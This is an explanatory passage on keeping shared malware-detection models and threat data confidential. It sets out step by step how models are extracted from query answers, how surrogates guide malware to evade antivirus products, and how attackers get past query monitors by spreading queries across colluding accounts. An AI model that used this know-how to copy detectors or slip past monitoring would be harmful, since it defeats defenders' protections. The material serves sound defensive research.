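# Keeping machine-learning models and data confidential in threat intelligence sharing

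## What threat intelligence communities share and what they want kept secret

Threat intelligence is information about attacks and attackers that helps others detect or prevent them. Banks, hospitals, power companies, government agencies and security vendors exchange it because attackers reuse tools against many targets, while each target sees only the attack on itself. A sharing community is a group of organisations that exchange threat intelligence under agreed rules. Members share information from inside their own networks, so a report that helps another organisation block an attack may also reveal who the victim was, what software it runs and how far the intruder got.

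Even a large security company sees only some of the threats in circulation. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (2022) compared the files one security vendor found on its customers' machines with the stream of files reaching VirusTotal, a service where anyone can upload a suspicious file and have many antivirus products scan it. The vendor detected 11.9 million malicious files that did not appear in the stream during the study, and 89.1% of them had never been submitted to VirusTotal.

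### One attack, from the victim's logs to another organisation's defences

*A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026), a study of how analysts produce threat intelligence, describes a typical case. An employee opens a PDF attached to an email. A script in the document downloads malware, which contacts a command-and-control server (the machine the attacker uses to send it instructions) and starts scanning the internal network. The malware finds a database service with the Log4Shell flaw, a 2021 vulnerability in a widely used logging library, breaks in, and sends gigabytes of data out over an encrypted connection on an unusual port.

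The victim's sandbox, which runs suspicious files in isolation and logs what they do, identifies the PDF as malicious. An intrusion detection system flags the traffic to the command-and-control server, and software on the individual computers records the scanning. Together these records describe the attack well, but they are full of the victim's hostnames and internal addresses.

An analyst now has to separate the attacker's traces from the victim's. The address of the command-and-control server is worth sharing, and so is the hash of the PDF, a short fingerprint that anyone with the same file can compute and compare. Such pieces of evidence are called indicators of compromise, or indicators. The analyst removes the employee's email address and the hostnames of the infected machines, which don't help anyone outside the organization. Software is bad at this sorting because attackers' and victims'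 hostnames look alike. Automatic extractors also tend to pick up the hash of PowerShell, a standard Windows tool that the attacker misused. The analyst also translates the observed behaviour into codes from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques (exploiting Log4Shell is T1190).

In the example, the result goes out as a public report in prose and as a STIX bundle for trusted partners. STIX (Structured Threat Information eXpression) is a standard format in which linked objects record, for instance, that an address belongs to a piece of malware that uses a certain technique. TAXII (Trusted Automated eXchange of Indicator Information) is the companion protocol that machines use to fetch these files from each other. The receiving organisation verifies that the bundle is authentic, checks whether its existing defences would catch the technique, blocks the address, and searches its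 past logs for it. If the address appears in those logs, the organisation has to look for an intruder in its own network.

Many communities do this on MISP, a widely used open-source platform for storing and exchanging threat intelligence. An incident becomes an "event" in MISP and its indicators become the event's attributes. MISP links events whose attributes match, so an analyst can see that two members have met the same server. Every event also carries a distribution level, which the author chooses:

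- *Your organisation only* keeps the event with the organisation that wrote it.
- *This community only* extends it to the other organisations on the same server and to those whose own servers synchronise directly with it.
- *Connected communities* lets it travel one synchronisation step further.
- *All communities* removes the limit.
- *Sharing group* restricts it to a named list of organisations.

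At the second and third of these levels, MISP lowers the setting by one step each time the event crosses to another server, so the event stops spreading. The Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that the incident responders' association FIRST maintains, governs sharing by people rather than servers. Red restricts information to the individual recipients. Amber allows recipients to share it with colleagues and clients who need it, and a stricter variant excludes clients. Green allows sharing with the wider community, and clear allows sharing with anyone.

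A distribution level controls where MISP sends an event, and a traffic-light label records a promise about how far recipients will share it. Neither encrypts the data, so whoever administers a receiving server can read what arrives there. Communities therefore rely on trust between people who know one another, and many form around a sector. An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), for example, brings together companies in one industry, such as finance or health. Governments also run sharing channels, such as the US programme Automated Indicator Sharing, which sends indicators directly to participants' security equipment. Most of these indicators come from government agencies, and relatively few come from companies.

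### How much the fear of exposure matters

Organisations often do not share threat intelligence even when they have the technical means. In *Privacy-Preserving Correlation of Cross-Organizational Cyber Threat Intelligence with Private Graph Intersections*, Preuveneers and Joosen list the usual reasons: damage to reputation once customers learn of a breach, legal liability, and the possibility that someone uses the information against the organisation that shared it.

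Vasan and colleagues surveyed 18 analysts, researchers and engineers from five organisations with dedicated threat intelligence teams. Eight had more than five years' experience. The 11 multiple-choice questions covered how participants collect and analyse evidence, what goes wrong when they share it, and where they see a use for AI. Participants could choose several answers and add their own.

When asked about the biggest problems in sharing, 17 of 18 respondents chose making sure that shared intelligence does not expose private information. Seven chose translation between formats, six chose regulatory compliance, and six chose recipients passing material on against the giver's wishes, which the traffic-light labels are meant to prevent. Sharing is also less automated than one would expect from the standards. Fourteen respondents share through private channels such as email and ten through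 platforms like MISP. Thirteen write their intelligence as free text, and only five use machine-readable formats such as STIX.

Fourteen of the same people considered finding and masking private information a promising use of AI, while 13 named data privacy as an obstacle to bringing AI into their work (15 named unreliable output). These views are compatible because a language model has to process the victim's name before it can remove it, often on another company's servers. Vasan and colleagues also had three language models redact incident reports. They included one that an organisation can run on its own hardware, partly for this reason.

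The survey had only eighteen respondents, all of whom already share threat intelligence, so it left out organisations that share nothing for fear of exposure. Respondents also only ticked the concerns they had, which doesn't show how much intelligence they withhold because of each one.

Vasan and colleagues report that 67% of security vendors analyse threats but only 17% share intelligence. These figures come from an experiment in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem* by Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), which measured something narrower than the figures suggest. The team wrote harmless programs that behaved suspiciously and uploaded one to each of 30 vendors: antivirus companies, sandbox services and platforms that aggregate intelligence. Whenever someone ran a program, it contacted a unique web address that encoded an identifier and a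 fingerprint of the machine. It also left behind a copy of itself that carried the identifier of the program that made it. If another company later ran the copy, the address it contacted showed the route the file had taken.

The 67% figure comes from the 20 of 30 uploads that were analyzed. The 17% figure is less certain. The paper's introduction gives it as the proportion of vendors that share, but the results section reports sharing after 16% of submissions, and the table of sharing links shows eight of the 30 vendors with at least one link to somebody else. The figure depends heavily on what counts as sharing, because some vendors that never passed on a file did pass on the domain name it had contacted.

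More importantly, these vendors were handling a stranger's upload, which is different from a bank reporting its own break-in. They may also have had a motive other than confidentiality. Galloway and colleagues point out that a vendor who delays sharing keeps its feed exclusive for longer, and one antivirus company seems to have passed samples on only after about two days. The 17% is therefore decent evidence that intelligence gets stuck, but weak evidence that secrecy is the reason. A community could also use the tracking method to check for leaks, by planting such a file under an amber label and watching whether anyone outside the group visits the address.

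### The legal setting

The law restricts sharing in some respects and protects it in others. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as Preuveneers and Joosen note, even an IP address is personal data if someone can link it to an identifiable person, so one of the most common indicators can fall under data protection rules. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is meant to reassure companies. It protects those that share under it from liability, including antitrust liability, and exempts their submissions from disclosure laws, but they must remove personally identifiable information (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2026). After its original ten-year term ran out, the Act lapsed from 30 September to 12 November 2025 and again for several days after 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine,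 *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). The latest short extension ends on 11 December 2026. In November, the House version of the annual defence bill would have renewed the Act for ten years, and the Senate version would not have (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants a provision against government pressure on online speech first. On 8 December, the House introduced a stopgap spending bill that includes another short extension (Matishak, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House spending bill*, 2026). Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a sharing community of companies, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing,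 though the uncertainty may have put off newcomers. The Act does not currently address AI specifically, and Daniel wants its definitions to cover distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copy of an AI model on the model's answers.

### Why share the detector as well

Indicators are easy to share but quickly become outdated. The attacker moves to another IP address, the owner of an infected machine cleans it, or a legitimate business acquires a domain name the attacker once used. A recipient who still blocks the old entry gains no protection and may cut off a legitimate site.

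Buying more lists does not obviously help, because they overlap so little. Bouwman and colleagues compared the indicators of two leading commercial vendors and found almost no overlap, either between the two or with four large open feeds. The few indicators that both vendors listed appeared in one vendor's feed about a month after the other's. *Sharing Machine Learning Models as Indicators of Compromise for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2021) cites these findings as a reason to also share detection models, which are machine-learning models that label files, traffic or events as malicious or benign. Unlike a list entry, a model can express conditions. For example, a model that recognises a flood of junk traffic by its rate, packet sizes and timing will still recognise it when the attacker switches addresses. The paper's system distributes these models through MISP, encrypted so that only authorised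 members can open them. Members can send back examples that a model got wrong, or adjust the model on their own data if they would rather not reveal them.

The argument from stale indicators is stronger than the one from low overlap. Low overlap is a reason to share more of everything, since a model trained at one company reflects only the attacks on that company, just as its list of indicators does. Models also go out of date as attackers change their methods, and they need more computing power than a list. The paper aims to show that existing platforms can support the exchange. It does not address the accuracy of any single model, so it leaves open how much shared models improve a community's detection of attacks. Sharing models makes confidentiality harder to protect, because an analyst can remove a hostname from a report before sharing it but cannot check a neural network in the same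 way.

What a model can leak depends on how it works and how others reach it. Its training data are the labelled examples from which it learned, for instance several thousand files, each marked malicious or benign. Its parameters are the numbers that training sets: the thresholds at each branch of a decision tree, or the weights of a neural network. For an input $x$, a model with parameters $\theta$ computes a confidence score $f_\theta(x)$ between 0 and 1, and labels the input malicious if

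$$f_\theta(x) \geq t,$$

where $t$ is a cut-off such as 0.5. With that cut-off, a file that scores 0.93 counts as malicious. The service may return the score or only the label, and the score tells an attacker more.

A community that circulates its model file gives every recipient white-box access, meaning they hold the model's parameters. If the community instead keeps the model on a server and answers queries, recipients have black-box access, meaning they can only send inputs and see outputs. Black-box access reveals less, but it can still leak information about the model and its training data. In model extraction, someone uses the model's answers to queries to build a copy, called a surrogate. Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the training data, and property inference means working out a fact about the training data as a whole, such as its mix of sources.

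### Who could learn what

Five kinds of asset are at risk once a community shares models along with ordinary intelligence. The four kinds of adversary that matter most each start from a different position.

| Asset | Fellow member | Platform operator | Outsider with query access | Thief of a member's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model parameters | Holds them if the community circulates the file | Can read any unencrypted file on the server | Has no file, but can build a surrogate from answers | Downloads whatever the account may download |
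| Training data | Can try membership or property inference on the model | Can do the same, and sees the data directly if members pool them on the platform | Can try inference from scores or labels | Can try whatever the member could, plus any data the account can open |
| Samples and incident reports | Reads them and may recognise the victim | Reads all of them, including those for small groups | Sees nothing directly, unless someone also posted them publicly | Reads what the account's groups receive |
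| Queries | Sees them if it hosts the model or list | Can log who asked about what, and when | Sees only its own | Sees the account's history, if the platform keeps one |
| Misclassified examples | Sees a real attack on the giver | Sees the same, with the sender's name | Can search for new ones by trial and error | Gets inputs that are known to fool the model |

Queries are easy to overlook as something to protect. A company that asks a server whether a domain is malicious reveals that the domain appears in its traffic, and an unusual query can signal that something is wrong.

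Misclassified examples are also risky to share. When the model wrongly passes a malicious file as benign, the other members need that file most to fix the model. But the file also reveals a recent attack on a named organisation, and until the model is fixed, it shows attackers how to evade detection by everyone who runs the model.

The outsider with query access may well be the malware's author, who wants to keep altering a file until the detector no longer flags it. The account thief is the worst case for most technical protections, because a stolen account gives the thief access to everything its owner could open, even if encryption keeps the platform operator out.

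### What it means to protect a computation

Some protections control who can open a file. Others let members compute a result together while keeping their own data private. For the second kind, input privacy means hiding the data while the result is computed. Output privacy is a separate goal, which is to limit what the result reveals.

Even a protocol with perfect input privacy can leak information through its result. Suppose two banks use such a protocol to count the malicious domains that appear on both their lists, and it reveals only that number. If one bank enters a list with a single domain, a count of 1 shows that the other bank has that domain on its list. A jointly trained detection model raises the same problem on a larger scale, because the finished model is itself a result that outsiders can study.

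Such protocols also differ in how much misbehavior they can withstand. Semi-honest parties follow the protocol but try to learn more from what they see, while malicious parties may also break it, for example by sending malformed messages or stopping halfway. Protecting against malicious parties usually takes more computation, and it still does not restrict what a party chooses to submit, so the bank with the one-domain list would still get its answer.

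The two members can instead let an outside party compare the lists. Preuveneers and Joosen use this arrangement as a baseline for their cryptographic method because it needs less computation. Both members have to assume that the outside party will neither act maliciously nor collude with the other member.

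## How a shared detection model is read or copied

With white-box access, a member can run a detection model offline as often as they like and look for inputs it gets wrong. A member with only black-box access must first query the model and train a surrogate on its responses. This takes more work, but the surrogate is often nearly as useful for finding those inputs.

### Reading the file

*Sharing Machine Learning Models as Indicators of Compromise for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, the paper that proposed distributing detection models through MISP, also contains a very simple example of what a recipient can read. In it, Preuveneers and Joosen set out to detect distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a server with traffic. They used a public research data set with one day of synthetic traffic and two such attacks. About 1.1 million of its 6.8 million connections were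 malicious. They described each connection by 13 fields, left out the IP addresses, trained on 80% of the connections and tested on the rest.

The first model was a decision tree of depth 2, which makes at most two comparisons before it labels a connection. It uses the number of bytes the server sent back and the number of packets the client sent. The model file is 1,713 bytes. On the test data, the tree reached an F1 score of 0.99996. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and a perfect score is 1.

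Anyone who opens the model file can read the threshold for the server's reply, which is 935 bytes. If an attacker gets the server to send a longer reply, the decision tree labels the connection benign. Preuveneers and Joosen confirmed this with captured packets, then tried the same altered traffic on four other kinds of model.

| Model | Learns from | File size | Altered attack |
|---|---|---|---|
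| Decision tree, depth 2 | Attacks and benign traffic | 1,713 bytes | Missed |
| Random forest of 20 trees | Attacks and benign traffic | 171,202 bytes | Missed |
| One-class support vector machine | Benign traffic only | 486,655 bytes | Caught |
| Small neural network | Attacks and benign traffic | 35,424 bytes | Caught |
| Autoencoder | Benign traffic only | 178,568 bytes | Caught |

The random forest did even better than the single tree on the test data but still missed the altered attack. An attacker who had read only the small tree could therefore have evaded the forest too, presumably because both models had learned from the same connections that short replies mean an attack. Keeping a good model confidential gives little protection if the community has already released a simpler one trained on the same data.

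The one-class support vector machine learns what benign traffic looks like and flags everything else. It caught the altered attack but also raised 202,272 false alarms, about 18% of the benign connections in the test set and too many for an analyst to work with. The neural network looked like the best of the five, with an F1 score of 0.99896, but Preuveneers and Joosen got it to mislabel a connection by making small edits to the 13 numbers that describe it. They did not build traffic that would produce those numbers, so it remains open whether a real attack could exploit this. The autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct benign traffic and flags whatever it reconstructs badly, did no better than guessing with the 13 numbers and needed a richer description with 77.

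These scores are near-perfect in large part because one field in the data almost separates the attacks from everything else. A detector for real traffic would contain many more thresholds, but anyone with the file could read those too. A neural network has no such thresholds to read, but someone with its weights can calculate how a small change to each input would change the score. They can also test thousands of candidate inputs on their own machine without anyone noticing.

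The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) describes an attack on Cylance PROTECT, a commercial product that used a neural network to label programs on customers' computers. Researchers at Skylight Cyber worked out which features the network relied on too heavily, then made simple changes to known malware so that the product labeled it benign. They reported success with about 85% of the malicious files they tested, while Cylance reported 50% in its own tests. Even at the lower rate, an attacker would need only a couple of tries, and the CERT Coordination Center judged the effort low in either case.

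Cylance issued a patch within three days. It removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, added checks for tampering and changed the model so that no group of features could dominate. The CERT Coordination Center expected this to stop the specific trick, but thought the remaining features almost certainly allowed others. It inferred this from the behaviour of neural networks that recognise images, and knew of no public evidence on whether the same holds for program files.

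In 2019 this kind of analysis took specialists. *The Defensive Stack is Exposed* (Elze, 2026) reports that language models have made it much faster. Elze's company, the security consultancy TrustedSec, examined five commercial endpoint products (security software that runs on individual computers) and did in days what used to take skilled reverse engineers weeks. The language model mapped and summarised the software and compared versions, while a person checked the results. A product that makes decisions on the customer's machine has to keep part of its decision logic there, and TrustedSec found rules, thresholds, lists of exceptions and local models. Some vendors shipped hundreds of rules that became readable after a single decryption step.

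Elze's "weeks to days" is a practitioner's estimate. He names no products and gives no timings, and TrustedSec sells security testing. He concedes that vendors can use the same tools on their own products, and that they have the source code, but he expects them to lag because a fix has to pass testing and a staged rollout, while an attacker can use a finding immediately. A community that shares its models should assume they face the same problem. Encrypting a model file keeps out unintended recipients, but each intended recipient has to decrypt the model to run it.

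### Solving for the parameters

The alternative of keeping the file on one server that answers queries gives some kinds of model almost no protection. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that a client can exactly recover a logistic regression, one of the simplest models in wide use, by querying it.

A logistic regression multiplies each of $d$ features by a weight, adds a constant $b$ called the bias, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

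$$f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The squeezing function $\sigma$ has an inverse, so a client who receives the score $p$ can undo it:

$$w \cdot x + b = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The client chose $x$ and has learned $p$, so only the $d$ weights and the bias are unknown. Each score gives one linear equation in these unknowns, so the client can solve for them with $d+1$ equations, as long as none follows from the others.

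Take a detector with two features, weights 2 and −1, and bias 0.5. The client knows none of these numbers and sends three queries:

| Query | Score | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | $b = 0.5$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | $w_1 + b = 2.5$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | $w_2 + b = -0.5$ |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -1$, which completes the copy. Querying (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) instead would have given only the bias and the sum of the two weights. The third equation follows from the first two, so the individual weights could not be determined.

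Rounding the scores offers only limited protection. With two decimals, the server in the example would return 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, and the client would calculate a bias of 0.49 and weights of 1.95 and −0.98. These small errors would make no difference for most inputs. Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding on models with more than two classes and found that rounding to four or five decimals did not hinder the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack that used only labels.

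On Tramèr and colleagues' two-class data sets, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and each copy gave the same label as the original on every input they tried. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not the amount of training data. If a community trained a logistic regression on millions of pooled samples, using the 2,381 features of EMBER, a public malware data set, a client could copy the model with 2,382 suitable queries. The client must know how the server turns a file into features and must find files that give independent equations. This is harder than entering numbers directly, though Tramèr and colleagues reconstructed the feature processing of Amazon's commercial service from its answers.

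Neural networks have no such simple solution, but an attacker can still train a network to reproduce the scores. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, Tramèr and colleagues needed 11,125 queries to train a copy that matched it on 99.96% of test inputs.

Copying a decision tree takes a different method, because its score jumps between values and gives no equation to solve. Each leaf, the end point of a path through the tree, usually returns its own combination of label and score, so the answer identifies the leaf. The attacker changes one field at a time and keeps halving the interval in which the answer changes until they find the threshold. In the denial-of-service tree, crossing 935 bytes flips the label. If replies could have any length up to 65,535 bytes, sixteen queries would be enough to find that threshold, so keeping the tree on a server would not have kept it secret for long.

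Larger trees take more queries to copy. A public spam-filtering tree with 219 leaves took 42,324 queries, and the copy matched it on only 87.2% of test emails because many leaves gave the same answer. The service that hosted such trees also accepted inputs with missing fields and gave the answer at the point in the tree where the calculation stopped. Incomplete inputs made it possible to reach a 99.7% match with 21,808 queries. Refusing them is therefore one of the easier restrictions for a server to impose, if honest users can do without them.

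### When the server returns only labels

A server can go further and return only labels, without scores. With a cut-off of 0.5, a logistic regression labels an input malicious when $w \cdot x + b$ is at least zero. In the example above, the query (1, 0) would return "malicious", and the client would learn only that $w_1 + b \geq 0$. Each query now gives an inequality, which many different models satisfy. Labels alone cannot reveal the scale of the weights and bias, because multiplying them all by ten would change the scores but leave every label the same.

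What the client can still find is the decision boundary, the line where the label changes. A query far from the boundary teaches little, since almost any plausible copy would have predicted the answer. A query close to it can rule out many candidates. The client does not know where the boundary lies, so it uses active learning, in which a model under training chooses its own next examples:

1. Query a small random batch of inputs and train a first surrogate on the answers.
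2. Let the surrogate score a large pool of unlabelled inputs.
3. Pick the inputs it is least sure about, with scores near 0.5, and query those.
4. Retrain on all the answers so far, and repeat until the queries run out.

With this method, Tramèr and colleagues needed an average of 827 queries to copy two-class linear models with more than 99% of labels matching. That is still a small number, though about twenty times as many as they needed when the models returned scores. Neural networks were harder to copy. Choosing queries cleverly hardly helped with them, and a 99% match took about 108,000 queries.

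*HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2022) tested several attacks on networks that sort small photographs into categories, allowing each attack 50,000 queries. It compared surrogates trained on the network's scores for every category with surrogates trained only on its labels. For a network with 100 categories, the best surrogate gave the same label as the original on 64.9% of test images when trained on scores, and on 34.6% when trained only on labels. With 10 categories, the best results were 81.4% and 72.4%. Hiding scores thus helps more when there are more categories. A malware detector with two labels has only one number to withhold, so the benefit would probably be smaller. Withholding that number also prevents analysts from sorting alerts by the detector's confidence scores.

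Differential privacy limits how much one training record can affect a model, but it does not prevent extraction either. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a training method that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. This method protects the training records perfectly, but a client can still recover the weights.

How good a copy has to be depends on what the attacker wants from it. A competitor who wants to sell a detector cares about task accuracy, meaning how often the surrogate is right. Someone who wants to evade the original cares about fidelity, meaning how often the surrogate gives the same answer as the original, including when the original is wrong. Researchers measure fidelity as agreement, the share of test files on which both give the same label:

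$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{\text{number of test files with the same label from both}}{\text{number of test files}}.$$

Suppose the original model mislabels 5 files out of 100. A surrogate that labels all 100 correctly is more accurate than the original but agrees with it on only 95 files. A surrogate that repeats the five mistakes and labels the rest correctly agrees with the original on every file, so it, unlike the first, shows an attacker what the original misses.

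### Surrogates of malware detectors and antivirus products

Antivirus products normally return a verdict without a score, so they already use score hiding as a defence. Ali and Eshete (2020), in *Best-Effort Adversarial Approximation of Black-Box Malware Classifiers*, tested how well this protects them when the attacker also doesn't know which features the detector uses. They turned program files into pictures, with one colour per byte value, and retrained an image-recognition network on the verdicts of two malware detectors. The surrogate models trained this way agreed with each detector on about 90% of files, although they shared no training data with it.

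*Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions* (Rigaki and Garcia, 2022, revised 2023) later reported higher rates of agreement. Rigaki and Garcia attacked three published malware models with up to 25,000 queries each, and four leading home antivirus products with up to 4,000 each. The products ran offline so that they would not update during the experiment. The best surrogates agreed with the published models on 97.8% to 99.1% of test files and with the products on about 97% to 99%. Two of the published models had been trained on some 20 million files, so copying them took far fewer queries than the number of files used to train them.

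These percentages can mislead, because any two good detectors agree on most files. With only two labels, a surrogate and its target disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. If the target is wrong on a share $e_t$ of files, the surrogate on a share $e_s$, and both on a share $e_b$, then

$$1 - \text{Agreement} = e_t + e_s - 2e_b.$$

The published figures therefore show how many of the target's mistakes a surrogate had copied. One product, which Rigaki and Garcia call AV1, was right on 98.20% of the test files, and its best surrogate was right on 99.11%. The product and the surrogate agreed on 97.37%. Solving for $e_b$ gives 0.03%, so the surrogate repeated hardly any of the product's mistakes. It was a slightly better malware detector than AV1 but hadn't learned much about AV1 in particular. This was partly by design, because the method also trained the surrogate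 on a public data set with correct labels.

The best surrogates of the published models also had the advantage of receiving each file's correct label as an extra input. One of the published models was right on 98.86% of files, so a program that returned only the correct label would have agreed with it equally often. The surrogate agreed with it on 99.11%. A simpler surrogate that did not receive the labels reached 98.92% agreement, and by the same calculation it repeated most of the target's mistakes. Copying a single published model therefore worked, but copying a whole antivirus product with 4,000 queries worked much less well than the agreement suggests.

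The results in the second half of the study fit this interpretation. Rigaki and Garcia used the surrogates to guide two existing tools that alter malware automatically, then measured how much of the altered malware each product still detected. With the more effective tool, offline detection fell from 89% to about 56% for AV1 and from 77% to about 47% for AV3. It fell only slightly for the other two products. With access to the vendors' cloud services, detection rose to about 83% for AV3 and almost 100% for AV4, but stayed below 60% for AV1. Published models not trained on the products' verdicts guided the tools about as well as the surrogates did. Guiding the tools with the product itself worked better than either, but was so slow that the researchers stopped one run after 24 hours.

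A study from September 2026 got much closer to the products themselves. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Black Box*, examined 11 antivirus products, among them Windows Defender, Kaspersky and the open-source ClamAV. They trained one surrogate per product on about 200,000 files. Besides the verdict, each surrogate learned to predict which parts of a file the verdict depended on. Average agreement was 97.43%. The same calculation shows what had changed since 2023:

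| Target | Target accuracy | Surrogate accuracy | Agreement | Target's mistakes repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV1 (Rigaki and Garcia) | 98.20% | 99.11% | 97.37% | 2% |
| AV4 (Rigaki and Garcia) | 96.91% | 97.98% | 96.93% | 33% |
| Windows Defender (Yang and colleagues) | 96.67% | 96.33% | 97.29% | 64% |
| F-Prot (Yang and colleagues) | 66.22% | 65.73% | 97.88% | 98% |

The clearest case is F-Prot, which labelled only two thirds of the files correctly and whose surrogate was wrong on almost exactly the same ones. Much of the improvement probably comes from the amount of data. When Yang and colleagues trained two of Rigaki and Garcia's surrogate designs on the same 200,000 files, the two designs averaged between 94% and 95% agreement and also reproduced most of F-Prot's errors.

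The predictions about file contents are a new kind of leak. For 93% of the malware samples, the verdict depended on fewer than 20 positions in the file. The regions the surrogates marked covered 85.07% of these decisive positions on average, but only 0.05% of all bytes. About 64% of the marked regions contained a decisive position. For Windows Defender, coverage was lower at 75%, and only 36% of the marked regions contained a decisive position. These scores compare the surrogates with the researchers' own measurements, because the researchers located the decisive positions by querying the products. They checked those measurements against ClamAV, whose detection rules are public. They found the rule that had fired for almost all samples, and their positions overlapped with it in 97% of those cases.

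The surrogates' agreement with the products also declined slowly. Yang and colleagues retested seven of the products after three months and again after seven months, and average agreement fell from 97.53% to 96.39% and then to 95.94%. They used the same test files each time, so the result shows that the vendors had changed few of their verdicts on those files. The test did not measure how well an old surrogate would predict verdicts on new malware.

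The experiment covered only scans of files at rest, not the monitoring that products do once a program runs. It left out files over 1 megabyte and concentrated on samples with fewer than 20 decisive positions. None of the products limited the number of queries, which mattered because locating the positions took 66.5 queries per malware sample on average. With roughly 100,000 malware samples in each training set, each product received more than 6 million queries.

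### Limiting and watching the queries

A server that hosts a community's detector can count queries, which is hard for a vendor whose product runs offline on customers' machines. A query limit would make the 2026 attack impractical but would have little effect on the earlier ones. At 100 queries a day, Rigaki and Garcia's budget of 4,000 queries would take 40 days to use, or four days with ten accounts. Ali and Eshete assumed that an attacker could get around a limit by waiting or by using several internet addresses. Waiting is a problem for the attacker only if the detector changes in the meantime, and the seven-month results suggest that antivirus verdicts change slowly. A low limit would also restrict honest members, who may want to check every attachment they receive.

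The host can look for suspicious queries instead of counting them. PRADA, a method from 2019, raises an alarm when the distribution of a client's successive queries departs from normal use. SEAT looks for accounts that send many similar inputs. HODA, the method from Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, uses snapshots of the model saved during training to determine how early the model settled on a label for each query. Labels for ordinary images tend to settle early, while labels for the artificial or unfamiliar images that attackers send tend to settle late. After 100 queries from a user, HODA compares their pattern with the normal one. It detected the attacks in the study with a high success rate.

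HODA depends on the attacker lacking a good supply of realistic inputs. That is plausible for photographs but doubtful in a sharing community, where members hold and exchange real malware. According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), PRADA and SEAT do well against large numbers of structured queries but may fail against attackers who imitate benign use. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) likewise warns that attackers can bypass these monitors, HODA included, by disguising the distribution of their queries.

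Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that PRADA and SEAT assume each account is either entirely honest or entirely hostile. An attacker breaks that assumption by mixing in ordinary requests or dividing the work among accounts. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that someone had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train a copy on its language models' answers.

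*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) reports the most thorough test of monitoring against colluding accounts. Khilar inserted simulated campaigns of 50 accounts into records of real chatbot conversations. Each account sent about as many queries as a typical user. Khilar developed the detectors on one set of weeks, froze them, and ran them once on 17 later weeks.

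Monitors that checked one account at a time caught 1% of the campaigns or fewer. Monitors that looked for groups of accounts with jointly unusual queries caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of the later weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. When half of each account's queries were ordinary text, two of the three group monitors caught nothing, while the third still caught 50% to 57% in the main test. The third monitor measures how closely the accounts' behavior changes together and ignores how unusual each account is. Its success rate fell from 98% to 32% when a campaign grew so slowly that the monitor came to treat the campaign's traffic as normal.

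According to Khilar, these results arise because honest users also act together, for instance when a class works on the same homework, so a monitor can detect an extraction campaign only if it looks more unusual than the most unusual honest group that week. Honest teams that ran a standard set of test questions from ten accounts set off the group monitors about as often as real extraction did. If the attacker forwards real customers' requests, there may be no difference to detect.

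Khilar's campaigns made up at least 14% of the accounts under observation, and he found no usable detector once the share fell to 2.5% or below. In a large chatbot service with millions of accounts, a campaign of 50 would be far below that level. A sharing community might have only a few hundred accounts, each belonging to a vetted organisation, so a hostile group would be harder to hide. But its honest members also have more in common than chatbot users do. When new malware spreads through the banking sector, dozens of banks will send nearly identical files to the detector on the same morning, and a group monitor could easily mistake that for a campaign. Because Khilar's results come from chat, a community would have to measure how similar its own members' queries are before relying on such a monitor.

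Monitoring also reduces members' privacy, because the host has to read their queries and keep a history of them. Encrypted prediction, in which the server computes on queries it cannot read, would prevent this exposure, but these monitors could not work with it.

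## What a model reveals about the data it was trained on

A detector's answers can also reveal something about the files it was trained on. Models usually do slightly better on their training examples than on new ones, and a client who can measure that difference can draw conclusions about the training data. The harm depends on what the data describe. If a hospital trains a model on patients with a certain disease, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training data learns that the person has the disease.

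A malware sample can also be sensitive because its presence in the training data can alert an attacker. Suppose an intruder writes a malicious PDF for one company and sends it to nobody else. If the intruder later learns that the PDF was in the training data of a community's detector, they can conclude that the company found the file and shared it. They also learn that defenders have a copy and are probably looking for the server it contacts, which gives them a reason to switch servers. They could not learn this just from seeing the detector label the file malicious, since a good detector also flags malicious files that were not in its training data.

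Facts about the data as a whole can be just as useful. A model trained on several members' network traffic may reveal whose traffic it was, or whether the machines that produced the traffic lacked an important security patch.

### Guessing whether a file was in the training data

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define membership inference as a game between a referee and an attacker:

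1. The referee draws a training set from some source of examples and trains a model on it.
2. The referee tosses a coin. On heads they pick an example from the training set, and on tails they draw a fresh one from the same source.
3. The attacker receives the example and its correct label.
4. The attacker may query the model and draw more examples from the source, then has to say "in" or "out".

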